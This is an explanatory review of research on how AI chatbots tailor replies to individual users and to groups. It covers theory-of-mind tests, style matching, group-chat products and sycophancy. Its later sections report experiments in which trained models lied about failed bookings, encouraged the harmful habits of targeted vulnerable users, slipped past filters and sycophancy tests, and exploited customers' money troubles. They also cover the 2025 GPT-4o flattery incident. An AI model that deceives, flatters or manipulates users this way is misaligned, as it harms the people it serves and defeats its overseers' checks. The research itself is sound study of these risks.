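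Language models can answer questions about false-belief stories, but these stories appear in many textbooks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites two requirements for a valid test. It must make the test-taker distinguish another person's mental state from its own knowledge, and it must rule out simpler explanations such as matching keywords. A model that had only learned to name the place where a character last saw an object would pass every standard false-belief test.

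One way to detect this is to change the story so that Sally no longer has a false belief, for instance by making the box out of glass so that she can see the marble as she walks in. A model that follows the familiar pattern will still answer "in the basket". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes how Ullman used small changes like this in 2023 to cast doubt on models' good scores. It also covers later research which found that many of the errors came from misunderstanding the physical situation. A model that doesn't account for people seeing through glass will give the wrong answer about Sally even if it tracks beliefs well.

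Models have improved since. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that most models in 2023 did worse than children aged 7 to 10 on some tasks, and reports that models which reason before answering hold up better when the task changes. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) used a stricter test. The researchers gave GPT-4o every combination of what a character wanted, what she believed was in a box and a basket, and how much effort each would take to reach, then compared its predictions with those of a mathematical model of human reasoning. GPT-4o failed to combine these factors as a coherent theory of other minds would. It is now an old model, and the result may not hold for its successors.

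Harder tests also include double bluffs, or questions about what one person thinks another believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several. But most still question the model about somebody's beliefs, while a chatbot has to take them into account without being asked. Suppose a user's meeting has moved from three o'clock to two, and her messages show that she doesn't know. If she asks where to get lunch at half past one, a good reply first tells her about the change. A model might answer correctly if asked when she thinks the meeting is, and still just recommend a café. Research on models' internals has a similar limitation. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) points out that this research has mostly used stories about third parties like Sally, while in a real chat the beliefs are the user's own.

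In communication games, which come closer to real conversation, one player describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out from several. Over repeated rounds, two people usually settle on a shorthand, so "the one that looks like a man kneeling to pray" becomes "the kneeler". This requires the speaker to keep track of what that particular partner will now understand. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of AI systems and mixed pairs, and found that all but the mixed pairs developed shared conventions. In an earlier experiment that it cites, which used pictures of baskets, AI pairs also failed to develop conventions and became less accurate over the rounds.

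The failure of human-model pairs at the description game is more relevant to tailoring than a high score on the Sally-Anne false-belief test, because the game involves adjusting to a real person. But the game rewards only brief and accurate descriptions, so a chatbot could be bad at inventing shorthand and still notice that a user has misunderstood her tax bill.

### Matching the user's style

People unconsciously copy each other's way of talking, down to pronouns and articles. Linguists call this accommodation, and a common measure of it is

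convergence = P(reply has a feature, given that the message before it did) − P(reply has the feature)

where P is the share of replies. If a chatbot hedges with words like "maybe" in 40% of its replies to users who have just hedged, and in 30% of its replies overall, convergence is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the overall rate matters because some features are common in everybody's writing.

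Language models adapt to the style of the conversation. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) tested open models on several kinds of dialogue. The models almost always matched the preceding text more closely than a random comparison did, and in many cases more closely than humans had. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) looked at vocabulary in real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, from a collection published in 2024. ChatGPT adapted to its users more than they adapted to it, and the users adapted to it about as much as people adapt to each other.

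A model can match a user's style without understanding anything about the user. Language models learn to continue text, and most texts keep the same style throughout, so some matching would happen anyway. *Do language models accommodate their users?* found that models match quite different categories of words from the ones humans match, which suggests a different mechanism. A shared topic can also look like matching. Someone who asks about a lease will use legal vocabulary, and so will any correct answer. A cleaner experiment would be to ask the same question in different styles and compare the replies.

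Models may need deliberate training to adapt to a user's dialect. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) proposes post-training models on pairs of examples so that they reply in the user's variety of a language, to a suitable degree. That degree depends on the user, since someone who writes in a regional dialect may want the chatbot to understand it without imitating it.

Matching a user's style can also backfire. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a paper on companion chatbots, explains how a system that adapts more can feel less personal. Users may not notice that it is copying their style, or they may notice only that its personality keeps shifting, and trust it less. A chatbot that only copied style would also give a curt answer to a user who writes three curt words, even if she needs a long and patient one.

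## Conversations with several people

In a private chat, every message comes from the same person and expects an answer. In a group, most messages go from one person to another, and whatever the system writes reaches everybody. That makes several things harder:

- The system has to work out who is addressing whom. "Can you send me that?" may be a request to the system or to a colleague.
- It has to recognise when to say nothing.
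- It has to decide whose wishes count. One member may want a quick answer while another wants to hear every option, and both will read the same reply.
- It has to keep confidences, since it may know things about one member, from private chats or connected accounts, that the others don't.

### When to speak

Developers mostly train language models to write the best reply to a prompt, so the models get little practice at staying silent. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach them when to do so. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16,000 discussions between two to six people and an AI assistant, which spoke up a few times in each and otherwise produced a symbol for silence. They cut these discussions into about 217,000 examples. In each one, a model saw up to eight recent messages and had to choose whether to speak. Speaking was right in about one example in seven, and in most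 of those nobody had asked the assistant to speak.

The error rates they report for the small open model Llama-3.1-8B work out as follows for every 100 turns:

| Version of the model | Speaks when it should (out of 14) | Speaks when it shouldn't (out of 86) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12 | 63 |
| Trained on the examples | 7 | 4 |
| Then trained by trial and reward | 11 | 20 |

Without extra training, the model interrupts constantly. Training on the examples stops this, but the model then misses half of its chances to speak. After reinforcement learning, in which it tries out responses and receives a numerical reward for each, the model takes most of those chances, but nearly two-thirds of what it writes interrupts someone.

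A much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, did little better. After training on the examples, it missed 49% of the turns on which it should have spoken, and 74% when it also had to write the reply. One likely reason is that silence is much easier to learn, since it is always the same symbol while a reply can take countless forms. These models are fairly old. The right answers also came from GPT-4 Turbo's scripts, so the scores measure agreement with another model on when to speak.

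For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants hold 35 typed discussions in groups of two to four, about research or about planning a trip or event. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 messages containing facts that would have helped. For each message, the group members themselves marked the ideal moment to receive it and the stretch of conversation in which it would have been acceptable. The researchers then replayed the conversations to 15 recent models, one turn at a time, and asked them at each turn whether to post the message.

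On average, the models sent a message at a moment someone in the group considered ideal 19.0% of the time when choosing live, and 57.8% of the time when they could read the whole conversation first. Most of their live mistakes were speaking too early, with 46.4% of messages coming before anyone in the group would have wanted them. Where the models' reasoning was visible, 93% of their justifications for speaking were only that the message fitted the current topic, and the models almost never considered whether a better moment might come later.

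Outsiders who did the live task hit an ideal moment 23.7% of the time, but they made only 192 attempts, so their lead over the average model could be due to chance. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 32.8%. Live timing is hard for people too, and the participants who set the standard did so in hindsight.

They also disagreed with one another. The whole group chose the same ideal moment for only 30% of the messages, although for 77% there was a period everyone found acceptable. Even with perfect knowledge of each member's preferences, a system would usually still have to disappoint someone or settle for a moment that everyone found acceptable.

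A system can be much more disciplined if its job is narrow. Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, built a voice assistant that sits in on a meeting about a document. It works like this:

1. A language model compares what people say with the document, and flags false statements and unanswered questions that the document could settle.
2. A second check looks for signs that the participants have since put the matter right themselves.
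3. If the model flags the same problem twice and nobody has fixed it, Jarvis waits for a pause, then speaks and cites the page.

In simulated meetings, Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of cases where the group solved the problem by itself. When the researchers removed the delay and the second check, it stayed silent for only 16% of the errors that people went on to correct. Both versions used the same fairly small model, so most of Jarvis's silence came from those rules.

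The researchers then tested Jarvis in 14 live Zoom meetings with 23 participants. Of the 164 interventions it prepared, 148 were correct, 15 were partly correct and one was wrong. It acted on only 52 of the 84 errors that the researchers had planted. Ten participants preferred a version that raised its hand and waited for permission, five preferred one that spoke without waiting, and eight said it depended. Jarvis doesn't tailor anything to the people in the meeting. What would be useful to say depends on the document, whereas for an assistant helping friends plan a holiday, it would depend on the friends.

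### One message for everyone, or one for each

The simplest way to adapt to a group is to change the grammar. A German speaker offering help says "dir" to one person and "euch" to several, where English uses "you" for both. Müller, Jeschke and Richert (2025), in *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?*, tested this in a museum in Bonn with a talking robot and an animated figure on a screen. A camera detected whether a visitor was alone, and the system addressed some groups in the plural and others in the singular. Among 188 visitors, the plural had no detectable effect on satisfaction with either the robot or the figure. Most of the groups were pairs, and people who have stopped to look at a robot may not mind a wrong pronoun much.

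The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, writes one statement for a whole group instead of tailoring a message to each member. The members give their opinions on a political or social question. A language model then drafts a statement that all of them might accept and revises it in response to their objections. To do this well, the system has to predict what each person will accept, which takes much the same skill as tailoring. It uses that skill to find the wording with the broadest support, like the generic message in the earlier worked example.

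In a group conversation, unlike a private one, somebody has to choose a rule for what counts as the broadest support. Suppose five people would rate one draft 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, 7.6 against 6.8, but the second is better for the least satisfied member.

Later researchers put the AI system into the discussion. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to pick a city to host a sporting event. Each member saw only some of the facts, and these favoured a city called Myloria, but all the facts together favoured Eldoron. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups usually choose the wrong option because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

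In some groups GPT-4o acted as facilitator. It had none of the facts, and posted every 90 seconds to encourage people to contribute and to keep a tally of pros and cons. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, typically someone who had been quiet, whereas human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. This kind of tailoring works in public because everyone sees the invitation but only one person has to respond. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator, and the groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts.

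Their decisions didn't improve. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose Eldoron, against 31% of those left alone, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had decided just by counting the good and bad points they had mentioned, 63% would have chosen it. The facilitator got members to share evidence, but they often kept to the city they had favoured at the start even after hearing it.

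Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, which is also the closest thing to a test of tailoring inside a group. They asked 138 groups of three to hire one of three candidates, again with the facts split between members. The facilitator, GPT-5, followed the chat and could summarise it, nudge someone who had gone quiet, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It stepped in only when it rated the likely benefit highly enough. In a third of the groups, each member had a separate facilitator that wrote to them privately. In another third, one facilitator wrote to everyone, and the remaining groups had no facilitator.

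| Facilitator | Groups that all chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Shared messages | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

The private messages could respond to what one person had said or left out, but they gave no advantage over messages to the whole group. With 46 groups in each condition, though, the true difference could be as large as about 20 percentage points in either direction. The facilitators knew nothing about the members beyond the chat, so the experiment doesn't show what a system with years of memory could do. Besides privacy, the two versions differed in how many participants saw a nudge, which was about three in five in the shared version and only one in four in the private one.

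Several things might explain why these groups improved and those of Alsobay and colleagues didn't. The newer facilitator chose when to speak and argued against hasty agreement. The task was also easier in one respect, because each member started with a different favourite and so the group never began with everybody preferring the same wrong answer. A group's choice also counted as correct only if the vote was unanimous, and both kinds of facilitator made unanimous votes much more common. Part of the gain may therefore have come from persuading a last holdout rather than from a better discussion.

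Participants preferred the shared facilitator. They rated it significantly higher on seven of eight questions, especially on whether it felt like a collaborator. Some of those who got private messages disliked that other members were getting different ones. One person in the shared condition wrote that the facilitator "seemed to understand me more than my teammates did", although it had sent that person no private messages.

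### What one member can learn about another

An assistant with access to private information can betray it without ever stating it. Suppose four friends are planning a trip with a shared assistant that can see one member's bank account. When everyone has enough money, it recommends hostels for one trip in ten. When it can see that someone is short of money, it recommends them for seven trips in ten. If the others thought at first that there was a 10% chance of this, then after reading "I'd suggest a hostel" they should raise it to

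(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 44%

The assistant hasn't mentioned money, and an instruction to keep members' finances secret wouldn't have stopped it from making a sensible suggestion.

Tailoring itself can reveal information about a user to the rest of a group, because tailored replies vary with *u*, the information about the user, and the other members can reason backwards from a reply to *u*. To reveal nothing, a reply must depend only on facts the whole group already has. A private chat doesn't have this problem, because only the user sees the reply.

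OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced conversations that a user could open to as many as 20 others. ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory in these chats or store new memories from them, though OpenAI said it was exploring controls that would let users decide whether to allow memory in group chats. Members could write custom instructions for the group, including a tone or personality. ChatGPT could therefore adapt to the group as a whole, but its information about each member came only from their profile and what they said in the chat.

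This is OpenAI's account of its design, which is weaker evidence than a test in which one member tries to extract another's secrets. The design also left some ways for information to get through. If a user added people to an existing private chat, the software copied that chat into the new group, presumably along with anything personal in it. If a member was under 18, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone. Putting the minor's needs first is reasonable, but an adult who noticed the change could guess that a minor was in the group.

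### Products built for groups

OpenAI began testing group chats in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November 2025, and a week later announced that it was extending them to all logged-in users on its free and personal plans. It said it had taught ChatGPT to follow the conversation and decide when to reply, though members could always call on it by name. Each reply counted towards the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering, so the software had to attribute every reply to one member, even though the whole group would read it.

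OpenAI's experiment with group chats lasted less than eight months. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join group chats from 9 July 2026, and existing ones would later become read-only. OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the product, and that it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative. It gave no usage figures and didn't mention any problem with how ChatGPT behaved, so the closure could mean that few people wanted the feature, that the model was bad at it, or that OpenAI had other priorities.

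Others are still investing in AI for group conversations. Humans&, a start-up whose founders include former researchers from Anthropic and xAI, raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion in January 2026, three months after its launch. According to Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood*, the founders describe their planned product as an "AI version of an instant messaging app". One of them, Andi Peng, left Anthropic partly because it prized models that work alone for hours.

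The investment firm Felicis gives a more technical reason for the venture in its announcement. Current training rewards a model for the most immediate "right" outcome, while a group's success depends on how well it works over time. If Humans& can train on longer-term results, its models might learn to risk briefly irritating people when that leads to a better decision later. But long-term rewards are harder to measure, and the developer still has to decide what counts as success for a group whose members want different things.

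Humans& released Persimmon, a model that simulates group chats, on 10 September 2026, according to a company profile on the job site Simplify. The profile lists its score for staying coherent over 80 turns as 60.7%, compared with 98.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Simulating a group chat is a different skill from being a useful member of one, but a good simulator could supply practice groups for training an assistant. That would work only if the simulated people behave like real ones, and Wang and colleagues cite research that found synthetic group conversations unlike human ones.

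On 19 October 2026, Wabi opened a shared assistant for group chats to the public. The company is led by Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika. Groups can use the assistant to plan a trip or build a calendar or tracker inside the chat. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reports that users may connect their email, calendars or financial accounts for certain tasks. The trip-planning example above could become a practical problem, depending on how Wabi separates those accounts from the shared chat.

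### Whether an audience restrains flattery

Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, and others have argued that group conversations could make AI systems less sycophantic. A chatbot that talks to one person can reflect that person's views back. In a group, it can't agree with everyone if they disagree with each other, and someone who isn't being flattered is more likely to notice the flattery.

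How far this works depends on who is in the group. Suppose that training rewards a system for the reactions of everyone present. A reply that endorses some opinion gains *a* points of approval from each member who holds it and loses *b* points from each member who doesn't. If *k* of the *n* members hold the opinion, endorsing it pays when

*ka* > (*n* − *k*)*b*, or equivalently *k*/*n* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

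If people dislike hearing a rival's view praised as much as they like hearing their own praised, then *a* = *b* and the system should learn to flatter any majority. If they dislike it twice as much, the system should learn to flatter only majorities of more than two-thirds. When everybody agrees, flattery displeases no one, so four founders who all love their business plan would get the same empty praise as one founder alone, and might trust it more because they had heard it together. The argument is strongest for divided groups, but even there the minority is protected only if its reactions count. If only the person who pays for the assistant rates its replies, the system learns to flatter her in front of her colleagues.

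An audience can also discourage honesty. Most people would rather hear privately that their figures are wrong, so a system that has learned to avoid embarrassing its users might correct them less in a group than in a private chat.

The experiments above bear on this only indirectly. Córdova and colleagues used the same model for private and shared messages, which is the right comparison, but they didn't measure flattery. They asked participants whether the facilitator had raised useful alternatives or counterarguments. The shared version scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants preferred the shared version in almost every other respect too, so this small advantage may only reflect their general opinion of it. The researchers had told both versions to play devil's advocate, so the results don't show what the model would have done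 by default.

The meetings with Jarvis show that people can tolerate public correction by a machine. Eighteen of the 23 participants rated its interventions as helpful, and they reported far more trust in its answers once it displayed the source on screen. But the lead participant had planted most of the errors it corrected, and everybody knew that some errors would be deliberate. That differs from being corrected over a real mistake in front of a manager.

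A direct test would give a model the same mistaken claim in private and in front of other people, vary how many of them shared the mistake, and count how often the model agreed. If the argument is right, the model should agree less often in front of a divided group than in private. It should agree just as often when the whole group shares the mistake, if the formula above is right.

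## Whether training for human approval produces tailoring

A model can learn to flatter people because they reward flattery, and it could learn to tailor its responses to them for the same reason, even if nobody asks it to.

### How a model learns from approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training in these steps:

1. The developer trains the model to imitate good replies, written by people or by other models.
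2. The model writes its own replies to many prompts.
3. Reward signals score each reply. They may measure whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
4. The developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then returns to step 2.

People can't score enough replies by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people will react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Meta from the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users can leave on a chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The reward model uses up to ten turns of conversation to estimate the chance that the latest reply will get a heart.

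In the notation used earlier, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

mean over (*q*, *u*) of *R*(*y*, *q*, *u*), with *y* drawn from *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *q*, *u*)

where *R* is the reward for reply *y* to question *q* from a user about whom the context reveals *u*. The formula doesn't mention tailoring. But the reply can depend on *u*, so the average is highest when each kind of user gets the reply that this kind rewards most.

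Suppose all users approve of a plain reply 50% of the time, while 80% of users approve of a warm reply 60% of the time and the other 20% approve of one only 30% of the time. Giving everyone warm replies would win approval 54% of the time, and giving each group the kind it prefers would win approval 58% of the time.

A model can get from 54% to 58% only if it can tell the groups apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its replies. It can therefore learn only what pleases annotators on average, unless they chat with it themselves and reveal something about themselves. When the feedback comes from users, the person rating a reply also wrote the messages it answers.

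### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would use this information. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and put it in four situations:

- A user with a problem such as gambling or smoking wants encouragement to carry on.
- A user wants to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails, and only the model can see the error.
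- A user is wondering whether to try something risky.
- A user asks a political question in a way that reveals their own opinion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these, then repeated the process with the new version.

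When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. For example, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets, it called the plan "clever".

The researchers then had most users with personal problems reward sound advice, while a susceptible minority rewarded encouragement. The model saw a short profile of each user, like the notes a chatbot's memory might hold, and the minority's profiles implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

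Targeting a small group of users adds very little to the average reward. If 2% of users rate a harmful reply 5 points higher, the average over all users rises by 0.1. But a model that can recognise those users can give the harmful reply only to them, so the other 98% of users' ratings stay the same and do nothing to discourage the targeting.

If a profile calls someone gullible, the model may be able to guess from that word how to treat them. In a further test, the profiles of the two groups differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red to keep gambling, but not those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had with gullibility. It must have learned this from the reward, because ordinary text couldn't have taught it that people who like red want such encouragement.

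In another test, susceptible users and other users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

These further tests used equal numbers of susceptible and other users, which makes targeting much easier. Suppose encouraging a susceptible user gains as much reward as encouraging anyone else loses. The model should then encourage a user only if it is more than 50% sure they are susceptible. If half of all users are susceptible, any hint is enough. If 2% are, the hint has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. A profile containing the word "gullible" could be strong enough evidence, but the guesses behind the 75% and 20% figures would be far too weak.

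Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn in training to identify rare users when a profile clearly labels them, and common users without a clear label. Identifying rare users from faint clues is harder, and a real provider's chatbot would have to learn to do that unless its memory happened to contain the label.

### Attempts to prevent it

Mixing ordinary safety training into every round did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them, which often helped but sometimes made the behaviour subtler. In the booking situation, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of their plans, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini was shown the booking errors and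 told that hiding them was deceptive, but it still let many of these conversations through.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety training improved the scores but didn't remove the behaviour. A general test will probably miss behaviour that a model shows only to a few people, because the test doesn't include messages from those people.

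Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers had it reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

### How far the simulation carries over

Models played all the users in the experiment, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful replies, so the result can't show how many real people would do so. Some of the situations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky option had a good experience by design. Williams and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that even a small minority of users who reward harmful replies would be enough to cause the problem.

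They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, but all of these models are small by current standards. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but this was too unstable to make the behaviour worse than training over one or two turns did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the influence over many hours that worried Barnes in *Risks from AI persuasion*.

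Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about newer models in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They gave 15 models a hidden instruction to get a customer to choose an option the model wouldn't otherwise recommend. The basic instruction didn't mention the customer's weaknesses, but 12 of the models used distress or money trouble the customer had disclosed to push that option. In the nine open models, the instruction increased this kind of pressure by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception, and pushed the option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

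Many recent models can therefore single out vulnerable people when doing so serves a goal they have. Jiang and colleagues gave models the goal in an instruction, whereas Williams and colleagues' models acquired one through training. Neither experiment tested whether the models that exploited customers would learn targeting from user feedback faster than other models.

### What approval did to deployed chatbots

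On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and more recent data. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces part of the company's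 first statement, in which it also blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release had generally looked good. The few users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it, but such trials count thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the new version anyway, and none of the tests it used to make that decision measured sycophancy.

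This is good evidence that training for approval can affect how a widely used chatbot behaves. But OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed, and its account doesn't show whether the model flattered some people more than others.

In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving hearts no weight, a little or a lot alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, or about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its score on the reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%.

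The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. The model also learned to say goodbye, since users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. This tactic requires no knowledge of the user. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in one case the model repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, but this is a difference between uses rather than between people. Han and colleagues don't report whether the tone changed more for some kinds of user than for others, which they could have checked by comparing how much tone varied between users in each of the three versions. Their results show that training for approval made the model more cheerful on average, but not whether it tailored its cheerfulness to each user.

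Feedback from a few people can also affect the replies everyone gets. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information.

### Training to win over an audience

Other experiments rewarded models for succeeding with an audience but gave them no way to learn tailoring. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages. The researchers then trained the models on the message the majority preferred. In a variant, the models also learned to predict what each of the 20 thought of the messages.

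Simulated audiences preferred the trained models' output to the originals' in up to 57.5% of comparisons. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even with instructions to stay truthful. False claims in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, the one exception, false claims fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%.

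Some of El and Zou's headline numbers exaggerate the trade-off. They pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The 14% rise was from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in a test set of 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's false posts is too large to dismiss as chance.

The message that most of the 20 people prefer is roughly the best generic message in the earlier formula. The models had information about what they were selling but none about the reader, so *u* was blank. Even the version that had learned how each person reacts had to write one pitch for everyone. Competition for approval can apparently make a model less honest without making it tailor its messages to each reader.

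Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how a language model's training affects real people's opinions. They trained a small Llama model in three stages. The first stage used text from conspiracy websites, which stopped the model from refusing to write persuasively. In the second, it learned to imitate persuasive arguments. In the third, it was trained on pairs of arguments for the same claim to prefer the one that had shifted a reader's opinion more. In the experiment, 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political questions and gave their opinions before and after each one.

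| Source of the texts | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model after conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| Model after persuasive arguments as well | 0.178 |
| Model after comparing arguments as well | 0.185 |

Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments made it clearly more persuasive. Training it further on which arguments had worked better produced no detectable gain. However, each of these groups had about 175 people, so the true gain could be as much as a third of the total effect after the imitation stage. Both stages also used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn in the later one.

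All the texts except the neutral ones were tailored to the reader's age, politics, stated values and other details, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of the argument itself. GPT-4's tailored texts did no better than neutral ones, which at least shows that adding personal details doesn't guarantee persuasion. The pairs of arguments contained nothing about the readers, so the last stage could teach the model which arguments work on people in general but not which work on a particular reader. The researchers also hadn't registered their plan in advance.

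### Uniform agreeableness and true tailoring

A chatbot that is equally cheerful with everyone isn't tailoring its replies, and the goodbyes at Meta are uniform in this way. Agreeing with everyone does count as tailoring, because the chatbot gives opposite answers to people with opposite views, but it only requires the single rule of repeating what each user has just said. GPT-4o's sycophancy looks like this kind. A chatbot that flatters people who enjoy flattery and is blunt with those who don't has to learn different rules for different users, as Williams and colleagues' model did.

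A model can learn to tailor its replies even when its reward is averaged over all users. In the example with warm and plain replies, the average was highest when the two groups got different replies. Training produces a uniform manner if the model can't tell users apart, if they all want much the same thing, or if training stops before the model has learned to treat them differently. The last is quite likely in practice. Most users in the example reward warmth, so a model can gain the first four points by being warmer with everyone, but it needs more data to learn who the exceptions are.

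Developers also train against sycophancy. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its training to steer models away from sycophancy. GPT-6.1-sol's refusal to pressure customers suggests that a current model can resist even a direct instruction to manipulate people, although Jiang and colleagues didn't investigate why it refused.

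Such measures should work best against flattery that everyone receives, because any tester will see it, and may do less about flattery that a model gives only to people who reward it. Williams and colleagues' filter similarly removed the obvious lie in the booking situation but left the subtler tactic. A developer would have to test the model with many different user histories and look at the worst results as well as the average.

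So far, the evidence from real users mainly suggests that AI systems learn to be agreeable to everyone in the same way. The clearest case of learned tailoring comes from simulated users designed to want different things. The two 2026 experiments can't show which is more common, because Jiang and colleagues put the goal in the instructions and Dalmiere and colleagues used training data that left out the readers.

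Training for approval could produce more tailoring as chatbots remember more about their users. OpenAI wrote in the same statement that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". If a provider trains on ratings from conversations in which the model can see a user's history, the ratings can reward treating people differently, and the history gives the model the information to do it.

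## Experiments with a single tailored message

Even if training leads chatbots to tailor what they write, they gain influence from it only if people respond. The simplest test is to show people one message that they can't reply to. Most of these experiments take place inside an online survey:

1. Participants answer questions about themselves, such as their age, party or personality, and often give their opinion on an issue.
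2. The survey software picks at random whether each person will read a tailored message, a generic one or nothing persuasive.
3. A language model writes the messages. Its instructions for a tailored message include the participant's answers. Its instructions for a generic one leave them out but are otherwise the same.
4. Participants give their opinion after reading, and the researchers compare the averages of the groups.

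Measuring what tailoring adds requires comparing the tailored message with a generic one. Random assignment avoids the delivery problem that made the Facebook campaigns hard to interpret.

Several well-known experiments, though, compare the tailored message with one meant for a different kind of person or one that a human wrote, and include no generic message.

### The first results

Sandra Matz, who led the 2017 Facebook study, later tested whether language models could write tailored messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that messages from ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 were more influential when they were tailored to the reader. The paper covered seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total.

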